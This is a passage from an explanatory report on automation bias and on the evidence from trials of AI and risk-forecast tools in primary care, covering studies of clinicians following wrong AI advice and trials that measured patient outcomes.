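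Unexpected names often caught GPs' attention. One GP described seeing a high score and thinking, "heck, what's he doing up?" But the practices already knew most of the patients at the top of the list, and some GPs thought patients at medium risk had more to gain from extra care.

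## What happens when the forecast is wrong?

A GP who lets forecasts influence her judgement will sometimes be misled by a wrong one. Suppose the man with loose bowels mentioned his weight loss to another doctor last month, but that doctor did not code it in his record and nobody asks again. The calculator treats the weight loss as absent and gives him a risk of, say, 1.8% instead of 4.65%. His GP thinks he looks thin and had meant to order a stool test, but the low figure reassures her, so she asks him to come back in a month instead.

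Automation bias means accepting a computer's output instead of checking it oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as this GP did. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the computer gave no prompt. If the practice used an eRAT, the missing code might keep the man's calculated risk below 2%. No box would then appear on the screen, and a busy GP might take that to mean nothing was wrong.

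The idea comes from research on aviation, according to Sánchez. Autopilots did not end crashes, partly because crews became complacent. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for more information or think through what they already have. It also gives examples from older medical software. In one study, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. In another, false alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall.

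Developers and guideline writers rely on the GP to catch a forecast's mistakes. But the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people do not always review an AI system's output effectively or consistently.

### Ear infections in primary care

The most relevant experiment took place in Sweden. For *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) recruited 33 GPs, 148 doctors training to be GPs and 78 medical students. Participants looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose between an acute infection, fluid without acute infection, and a normal ear. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order with an AI system's probability for each diagnosis.

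Unknown to the participants, the AI system did not exist. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that the diagnosis with the highest probability was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. It rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with correct advice. It fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice, although participants were on average as confident in their answers as before.

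Hedman and colleagues summarised the AI's influence with three ratios:

- Technological impact is the error rate without the AI divided by the error rate with it. It was 1.4, so participants made fewer errors with the AI.
- Automation bias covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the number of answers that then became wrong divided by the number that stayed right, which was 174 to 148, or 1.2.
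- Detrimental algorithmic aversion covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the number of answers that stayed wrong divided by the number that became right, which was 746 to 784, or about 0.95.

The second ratio fell with experience:

| | Medical students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
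| Right answers lost after wrong advice, as implied by the ratio | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Accuracy on the three photographs, without and with the AI | 35%, 17% | 40%, 24% | 42%, 27% | 56%, 36% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced doctors gave up nearly half of their right answers. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's, though they still did best because they had started far ahead. The researchers conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group, because its ratio was below 1. They treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, but a ratio of 1 already means that people gave up half of their right answers.

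Some participants would have changed their answers on a second look anyway. But participants abandoned a right answer only 9% of the time when the AI agreed with it, compared with 54% when the AI disagreed. The three photographs were harder than the rest, which could explain part of that difference but probably not most of it.

Judging by the counts, participants also seemed unable to tell good advice from bad. They changed to the right answer in 51% of cases where the AI correctly disagreed with them, and to a wrong answer in 54% of cases where it wrongly disagreed. The most experienced doctors were more selective, with rates of about 60% and 47%. The figures for correct advice may be too low, because the published counts give an overall accuracy of 70% with the AI, while the researchers report 75%.

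### Wrong suggestions and missing prompts in radiology

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medical AI is older and found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI system had suggested a category for each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

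When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Because this compares wrong advice with right advice, it overstates the harm of wrong advice relative to no advice. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

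A smaller experiment tested omission errors. Sánchez describes how ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when working without the prompts, but only 39% when working with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports eye-tracking data showing that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong, so screening units should not expect losses this large.

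An eRAT could affect GPs in a similar way. A GP who has got used to the prompts may start to assume that a patient is at low risk when no prompt appears, even though the patient may not be.

### Faulty advice from a language model

Doctors can also follow bad advice that they have chosen to consult. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to complete them. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could look at ChatGPT's recommendations for each case, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

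Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases averaged about 28 points.

The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from faulty AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse faulty advice is than good advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice.

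A GP may follow a consultant's mistaken advice as well as a mistaken AI forecast. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate by about the same amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### How planted errors shape the results

Automation bias looked trivial in a recent trial with a real model. For *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it. Pathologists were right without the AI and wrong with it in only 32 of 5,264 paired readings (0.6%).

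However, that percentage includes all the readings in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in just 120 readings (2.3%), and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched its mistake. Without the AI, the pathologist had been wrong in 81 of those 93 readings and right in the other 12.

The published figures imply that pathologists were right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings. They therefore switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in at least 31% of the readings where they were right without it. That rate may be lower than the 54% in the Swedish study, but it is still substantial. The overall harm was small mainly because the AI was rarely wrong.

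| Study | Cases with wrong advice | Source of the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues | 14% | Made up by a researcher | Accuracy on these cases fell from 41% to 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten correct cases | Made up by the researchers | 20% to 46% right with wrong advice, about 80% with right advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% | Put into ChatGPT's answers | Scores 14 points lower across all cases |
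| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | The model's own | Right diagnosis lost in 0.6% of all readings |

The effect of a model's errors depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how often. The lung model's mistakes were mostly on cases that the pathologists also got wrong, so its bad advice could do little to lower their accuracy. Researchers who invent errors can put them on any case, including those that doctors would otherwise find easy. If a real model fails on the same patients as doctors do, its errors will reduce accuracy less than invented ones. But it will also be poor at catching doctors' mistakes, because it will fail when they most need help.

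Experiments that plant many errors exaggerate how often doctors get bad advice, but they may also understate how readily doctors accept it. A doctor who sees three bad recommendations in six cases has reason to become suspicious, while one whose software is right 98% of the time gains almost nothing from checking it and may be less prepared for the next mistake.

If the AI makes no errors in a study, the study can't show the harm of following it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments, about half of them general practitioners. When doctors had missed a small collapsed lung, an AI alert led them to order a CT scan 62% of the time. The researchers make clear that every alert was correct. If some had been false, doctors who followed them could have sent healthy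 patients for scans.

### A break-even error rate

Whether a fallible tool improves accuracy overall depends on how often it is wrong, how much its right advice helps and how much its wrong advice hurts. Suppose right advice raises accuracy by *b* percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by *c* points, and the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The average change is then (1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *c*. This is above zero as long as:

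*e* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If right advice raises accuracy by 7 points and wrong advice lowers it by 50, the tool improves accuracy overall only if it is wrong in fewer than 7/57, or about 12%, of cases. The 7 and 50 are assumptions, but they show how a modest benefit can quickly disappear as errors become more common. The tool would add about 4 points on average if it were wrong 5% of the time, but subtract about 4 if it were wrong 20% of the time.

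The rule also applies to the mammography experiment, although its figures do not separate the accuracy gained from right advice (*b*) from the accuracy lost to wrong advice (*c*). If the mammograms were equally difficult, the difference in accuracy between cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice is *b* + *c*. This difference was 60 points for inexperienced radiologists and 37 for very experienced ones. If right advice had added 7 points for both groups, the break-even error rate would have been about 12% for inexperienced radiologists and 19% for very experienced ones. The tool was wrong in 30% of the test cases, well above both rates.

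In the Swedish study, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so the gains and losses would have cancelled out at an error rate of 50%. But accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice was only 41% to begin with, which limited how far it could fall. If the researchers had put the errors on easier photographs, accuracy could have fallen further, and the gains and losses would then have cancelled out at a lower error rate.

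An average error rate can also hide harm to some patients. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time overall might be wrong 20% of the time for patients with incomplete records. Given the assumed gains and losses, the tool would improve accuracy across the practice but reduce it for these patients.

The rule also counts every mistake equally, which does not suit GPs who worry more about missed cancers than unnecessary referrals. If each point of accuracy lost to wrong advice counted twice as much as each point gained, the 12% limit would fall to 6.5%. For a cancer forecast, it would make more sense to calculate false reassurance and false alarms separately and give each its own weight.

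### Why a wrong percentage is hard to notice

In most of these experiments, the advice was a diagnosis or a category that was either right or wrong. But one patient's outcome cannot show whether a risk forecast was right. QCancer's 4.65% for the man, for example, would be wrong if the risk among patients like him were 10%, whatever his own outcome.

A radiologist can check an AI system's mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot. Sánchez suggests that such easy checks may be one reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. A GP can check that a risk calculator has the patient's correct age and symptoms, but has no independent way to check the percentage it gives.

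GPs also see too few cancers to notice a moderate error in a risk calculator afterwards. If a calculator gave a 2% risk to patients whose real risk was 4%, it would wrongly put them below NICE's 3% threshold. But a GP with 50 such patients would see only about two cancers, instead of the one expected from the calculator's figure.

A model can be widely used before anyone notices that its forecasts are poor. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to judge the model's overall performance.

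The only experiment covered here that tested wrong estimates of cancer risk used much larger errors. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting the estimate. For each case, half of the trainees saw a reasonable estimate and the other half saw one 33 to 80 percentage points away from it.

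Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. When the patient had cancer, the figures were 92% and 48%. Wrong estimates barely affected trainees in their last two years, whose overall figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. They also distrusted the wrong estimates, rating their confidence in them at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior trainees.

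These results show that a wrong percentage can mislead doctors, at least when a written interpretation comes with it. They are weak evidence about whether experienced doctors would notice a realistic error. Anyone who knows breast imaging would see that a 10% risk is wrong for a report describing an obvious tumour, but a cancer risk of 2% instead of 4% for a man with loose bowels would look reasonable.

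One advantage of a percentage over a diagnosis is that it leaves room for doubt. A GP who reads "2%" knows that the patient might have cancer. But if the software only shows a prompt when the percentage reaches a threshold, the GP can't see how close the patient's risk was to it.

### Explanations as a safeguard

Explanations can make advice more persuasive without making doctors better at judging it, so they are a weak safeguard against wrong forecasts. Sánchez points out that the usual explanations of complex models are only approximations, calculated after the forecast, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same forecast. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias.

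Showing users the evidence itself might work better than showing them an explanation. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines sentences in a child's notes that match the official criteria for autism, then suggests a decision based on how many criteria it has found. Users can judge each underlined sentence for themselves. The researchers asked 21 American clinicians and trainees to decide whether to refer children for an autism assessment. Each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software.

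The visible evidence did not prevent mistakes. Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software was right and 40% when it was wrong. Among those who had not finished their medical training, the figures were 69% and 0%. Fully trained clinicians were right in 67% of decisions when the software was wrong, but this figure comes from only six decisions, and the 0% comes from only four. Participants were about equally confident whether the software was right or wrong.

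The researchers meant to remove any mention of the diagnosis from the notes, but in one case they missed a sentence saying that the child, River, had autism. The software wrongly suggested that he did not. Two of the six participants who used it on his case decided correctly, compared with three of the six who did not use it. These groups are too small to blame the software, but the mistakes show that clinicians can overlook even a plain statement in a long record. Underlining may make this worse if people read only the underlined parts.

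Displaying probabilities may not be enough either. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output. The fictitious AI in the Swedish study did this, and participants still gave up more than half of their right answers when it was wrong. But its probabilities were invented, so participants could not use them to tell which suggestions to doubt. A real system could do better if it gave lower probabilities when it was more likely to be wrong.

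### Difficult cases and time pressure

Doctors seem to rely more on wrong advice when they are unsure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a study in which AI improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. It also describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Most of a GP's decisions about possible cancer are hard too, because the symptoms are vague and the risks are low.

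Van Zyl writes that automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly. This is plausible, since checking takes time, but none of the experiments described here tested it. Hedman and colleagues gave everyone 30 seconds per photograph, and Qazi and colleagues gave everyone 75 minutes, so neither study can show what happens when doctors have more or less time. A GP who is running late might accept a low forecast without looking at the entries behind it, or might ignore the forecast. A heavy workload could therefore increase both kinds of mistake, and nobody seems to have measured which it increases more in general practice.

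The timing of the advice may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which an AI system made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas, and it reports a sign of over-reliance. A doctor who has not yet reached a view has nothing to compare the suggestion with, unlike the Swedish participants, who had already diagnosed every photograph on their own.

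### How far experience protects

In nearly every study that compared them, more experienced doctors handled wrong advice better than juniors did. The pattern is unusually clear in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine doctors read brain scans with and without an AI system that raised false alarms about aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. But each group had only three readers, so one stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the result.

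Experience protected some doctors more than others. The senior trainees in the Turkish study barely changed their decisions, while the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were right less than half the time when given wrong suggestions. Juniors also tend to gain more from good advice. In the lung trial, AI raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 points and senior pathologists' by 4.4. A practice that withheld forecasts from its trainees to protect them from errors would therefore lose some of the largest benefits.

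Long experience may not protect GPs in the same way. A specialist in breast imaging has read thousands of mammograms and learned the outcomes of many of them, whereas GPs see few cancers and do not seem to get better at estimating the risk. Experienced GPs may be better at noticing that a patient looks ill, which could help them reject a forecast that is far too low, but they are probably no better at recognising that a forecast of 2% should have been 4%.

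Doctors may also lose skill if they come to depend on software. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, the specialists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study does not show whether the drop lasted.

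## Do patients do better when clinicians are given forecasts?

There is little evidence so far that patients become healthier when their clinicians receive forecasts. In some trials clinicians made more diagnoses or better decisions. But few researchers in general practice have measured what happened to patients afterwards, and those who did mostly found no clear benefit. In one large Welsh trial, patients used more hospital care after their practices got the forecasts.

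### From a forecast to a benefit

A forecast helps a patient only if five steps succeed. Software must compute it from a record that contains the right facts. A clinician must see it while there is still something to decide, believe it, and act on it, and the action must work.

A tool can work fairly well at every step and still help few people. Suppose 100 patients with undiagnosed cancer visit practices that use eRATs, the prompts that appear when a patient's estimated risk reaches 2%. The software flags 80 of them. GPs read 80% of those prompts, believe 80% of the ones they read, and refer 80% of the patients whose prompts they believe, which makes 41 referrals. If earlier diagnosis improves the outcome for half of these patients, about 20 benefit. But if GPs would have referred 70% of those 20 just as soon without a prompt, only six benefit because of the software. These percentages are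 invented, but they show how an accurate tool can have an effect too small for a trial to detect.

Accuracy studies test only the computing step. Vignette experiments test whether GPs believe a forecast and what they say they would do about it. Researchers have to follow real patients to test all five steps.

### Predicting admissions without a way to prevent them

A randomised trial called PRISMATIC tested PRISM, the Welsh model that forecasts emergency admissions. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 230,099 patients at 32 practices. The researchers sorted the practices into 11 groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups would get the software. Every practice started without the software and had it by the end, so the researchers could compare each practice before and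 after it got the software, and also with practices still waiting.

After the software arrived, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department attendances by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. Death rates did not change. NHS costs rose by £76 per person per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), while the software itself cost 11p per person in the first year.

The 1% comes from an analysis on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers used because a few patients have very many admissions. In ordinary units, the adjusted increase was about five admissions a year per 1,000 people, on top of about 160. The scale matters more for patients at high risk:

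| PRISM risk group | Patients | Adjusted change in emergency admissions per 1,000 people a year | Adjusted change in NHS cost per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 182,955 | +2 | +£61 |
| Next 15% | 34,311 | +53 | +£137 |
| Next 4.5% | 10,292 | −35 | +£134 (not significant) |
| Highest 0.5% | 1,129 | −63 | +£908 (not significant) |

On the logarithmic scale, admissions rose in all four risk groups, and most in the highest-risk group. This result and the one on the other scale could both be true if more high-risk people had at least one admission while the most frequently admitted had fewer. But the conclusion that admissions rose most among the highest-risk patients depends on the choice of scale.

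Snooks and colleagues suggest that the forecasts drew GPs' attention to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. The payments that Welsh practices received for reviewing high-risk patients may also have contributed. Practices in the trial received this money throughout, but they did not have to review anyone until they had PRISM. The trial therefore tested the software together with the obligation to review patients, and cannot separate their effects.

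The forecasts also seem to have failed at two of the five steps. Staff logged in to see them only 260 times in total, or about eight times per practice, and most practices just printed lists for the paid reviews. GPs also had little new to offer the people on the lists, because practices did not get the extra access to community teams of nurses and other professionals that had been planned. A GP who learns that a frail patient has a 60% chance of an emergency admission, and has no extra help to arrange at home, may reasonably decide that hospital is the safest place.

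That explanation does not fit the costs very well. The published figures imply that nearly nine-tenths of the extra spending was on the 95% of patients at lower risk, whom practices had little reason to review. Eight logins per practice seem unlikely to have caused this. The increases may instead have had another cause. Practices had the software in the later months of the trial, when their patients were older and NHS use may have been rising anyway. The researchers adjusted for season and trend, but an imperfect adjustment would make a general rise look like an effect of PRISM. The trial is therefore better evidence that PRISM did not greatly reduce admissions than that it increased them.

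The trial has wider relevance because governments had already adopted the idea. NHS England committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to a similar scheme. Over 95% of practices joined, and most of them used risk models. A planned national evaluation never took place.

### Patients whom GPs would have followed up anyway

An Australian trial of prompts about possible cancer had a different problem. GPs were already doing most of what the software recommended. The software, Future Health Today, checks patients' records every night for three kinds of abnormal blood result: signs of anaemia or iron deficiency, a high platelet count, and a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. When a GP or nurse opens a flagged patient's record, a box on the screen recommends what to do next. The software is similar to the eRATs, but it applies fixed rules and does not forecast the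 probability of cancer.

*Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* (Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned practices to get either these prompts or a version of the software for kidney disease. In the 40 practices that completed the trial, 7,555 patients had one of the abnormal results. Practices with the cancer prompts followed up 76.0% of these patients according to guidelines, and the others followed up 70.0%. Adjusting for practice size, local deprivation and similarities between patients at the same practice reduced the difference to 2.6 percentage points (confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9). Within a year, 26 patients in the practices with cancer prompts and 30 in the others were diagnosed with cancer.

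The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that practices without the prompts would follow up only 30% of patients. Those practices actually followed up 70%, so the prompts could have helped only 30 patients in every 100, rather than the expected 70. The practices had volunteered for a project about improving care, so they may already have been unusually careful. The definition of follow-up was also generous. Repeating the blood test was enough for a patient with a high platelet count, so the 70% does not mean that GPs thoroughly investigated 70% of patients for cancer.

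Chima and colleagues contrast their result with that of an American trial, in which a similar trigger shortened the time to diagnosis for bowel and prostate cancer. That trigger also flagged blood found in stool tests, which GPs usually order because cancer is already a possibility.

Chima, Hunter and colleagues (2025, *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool*) interviewed staff and examined technical records from the 21 practices with the cancer prompts to find out how they had used the software. Most practices had used only the prompts. The software could also list all of a practice's flagged patients, but staff had to log in to a separate web page and work through several steps, and few did. Between two and nine people attended each online teaching session.

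The COVID-19 pandemic made things worse during the trial, as did the departure of nine of the staff members responsible for the software. Some inner-city practices also had mostly young patients and rarely saw a prompt. In one of them, the software flagged only 14 people all year.

Some GPs also doubted the prompts about platelets. The software flagged counts above 400, but some laboratories report anything up to 450 as normal, so a GP could see a warning about a result the laboratory had called normal. Chima and colleagues think this may have reduced trust in the recommendations. They could not check how often GPs saw or dismissed a prompt, because the data on software use were incomplete. Even so, 17 of the 21 practices chose to keep the software after the trial, which suggests staff found it useful or at least not a nuisance.

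### Finding disease that clinicians cannot see

The clearest success in primary care comes from EAGLE, an American trial. It tested the AI tool whose users Barry and colleagues interviewed. The tool reads electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and flags patients who are likely to have a low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart is pumping weakly.

The EAGLE trial randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the AI's results or to work as usual. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) reports that teams with the AI diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams, or about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small.

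The two groups ordered similar numbers of echocardiograms, the ultrasound scans that confirm the diagnosis. Teams with the AI found more disease because they used more of their scans on patients the AI had flagged.

Several things probably made this easier than preventing emergency admissions. The AI ran automatically on an ECG that the patient had already had, so nobody needed to enter data. It detected patterns that clinicians cannot reliably see, whereas Welsh practices already knew most of the people at the top of PRISM's lists. A positive result also had an obvious next step, and doctors have effective drugs for a heart that pumps weakly.

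Even so, roughly half of the flagged patients had no further investigation, both in EAGLE and in a similar trial of 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*). Like EAGLE, the hospital trial found more disease without more scanning overall, there because doctors asked cardiologists to see more of the flagged patients.

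An extra diagnosis does not necessarily benefit the patient. Some of the extra patients diagnosed may have started a useful treatment years earlier than they otherwise would have, but others may have had a mild problem that would never have troubled them. Neither trial was designed to show that patients stayed out of hospital or lived longer, and Bollmann and colleagues say nobody has yet shown either.

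### Cancer prompts and stage at diagnosis

The most important trial of the forecasts that GPs in England can already use is ERICA, which tests the eRATs. ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), an entry in a public register of trials, describes a plan to randomly assign 530 practices either to get the software or to carry on as usual. The software covers six cancers: lung, bowel, bladder, kidney, ovarian, and stomach or gullet.

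The main outcome is the proportion of these cancers diagnosed at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is likely. This is closer to what patients care about than the number of referrals, but it can rise without any patient benefiting. Suppose practices without the software find 100 cancers, 50 of them early. If practices with the software find the same 100 plus ten slow-growing early cancers that would never have caused harm, their proportion of early cancers is about 55% rather than 50%. The researchers will also count cancers, emergency diagnoses and deaths within a year, which should help them recognise whether this has happened. They also plan to estimate the harm from additional colonoscopies and other tests.

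No results seem to be out yet. The register entry, last edited in February 2025, lists only a paper describing the plan, although the researchers had intended to publish by December 2025. Abel (2026), writing in October in the *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog*, says that the Exeter group that developed the tools is still trialling them in GP record systems. The pandemic interrupted recruitment, which ended only in January 2025, and some of the cancer registry data take about a year to become available.

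### Better decisions, similar outcomes

The two studies of AI Consult measured clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. AI Consult gives advice and does not forecast risk, so the results apply only indirectly to tools like QCancer. The tool runs inside the record system of Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and do much of the work that GPs do in Britain. As an officer types, a large language model checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read and acknowledge a red warning but may then ignore it.

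*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who did. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% with it and 55% without.

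It is unclear whether the tool helped patients feel better. When Penda called them about a week later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. OpenAI, which makes the language model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, officers often ignored the software's warnings. In the first month, officers who could see the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as officers whose software generated the warnings but hid them. Penda then began coaching officers individually and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and they acted on more of the warnings. A practice that only installed the software might see less improvement.

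*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an independently funded randomised trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others.

These percentages are not a fair comparison, although they make the tool look slightly harmful. The researchers randomly assigned officers rather than patients, and the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance alone could create a difference. After adjustment for the clinic and the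 officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That would mean about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

Reviewers again thought that officers with the tool made better decisions. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But in both studies the reviewers saw only what the officers had written, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the ratings more than the care. The two groups in the trial were similar on several more direct measures, with officers about equally likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure, and to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist.

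In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. A newer model would probably detect more problems, but most of GPT-4o's warnings were already sound, so Penda might gain as much by getting officers to act on warnings as by switching models.

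Even perfect use of the tool might have had little visible effect, because about 98% of patients recovered without treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many primary care patients have conditions that get better without much help, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions. Any trial of cancer forecasts has the same problem, because most patients with worrying symptoms do not have cancer.

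### The evidence across primary care

A systematic review published in October 2026, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, had similar findings. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 records for studies that compared clinicians using AI with usual care or simpler software, and found only 11. They judged the four randomised studies to have a high risk of bias and the other seven to have a serious or critical risk. The search ended in June 2025, before either AI Consult study was published. The review includes EAGLE but not PRISMATIC or the Future Health Today trial.

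Results were most consistent for narrow tasks with an obvious next step, such as screening for one disease. Patients rarely did better where treatment had to suit the individual, as with chronic pain. This pattern is plausible, but the researchers decided to look for it only after registering their plan, and each category contains three or four studies.

Only a few of the 11 tools estimated an individual's risk or likely response to treatment. In an American trial of 184 children, clinicians received a report every three months with each child's estimated risk of an asthma attack in the next year and suggestions for treatment. The reports reduced clinicians' workload but did not significantly improve control of the children's asthma. In a Dutch study, GPs saw how well each antibiotic was likely to work for a patient with a urinary infection, and more of their patients recovered after treatment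 than in comparison practices. But the study did not assign practices at random, and it had industry funding.

Naye and colleagues also found that no study had reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overruled it. Without this information, if patients did no better, nobody could tell whether the AI's advice was poor or clinicians had ignored good advice. Only two studies included a plan to record harm to patients.

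### How an accurate forecast can do harm

A forecast can be accurate and still make patients worse off, because it may lead doctors to treat the wrong people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts who will live at least six months, and then treats only patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

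Suppose there are equal numbers of patients with slow and fast tumours, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow ones:

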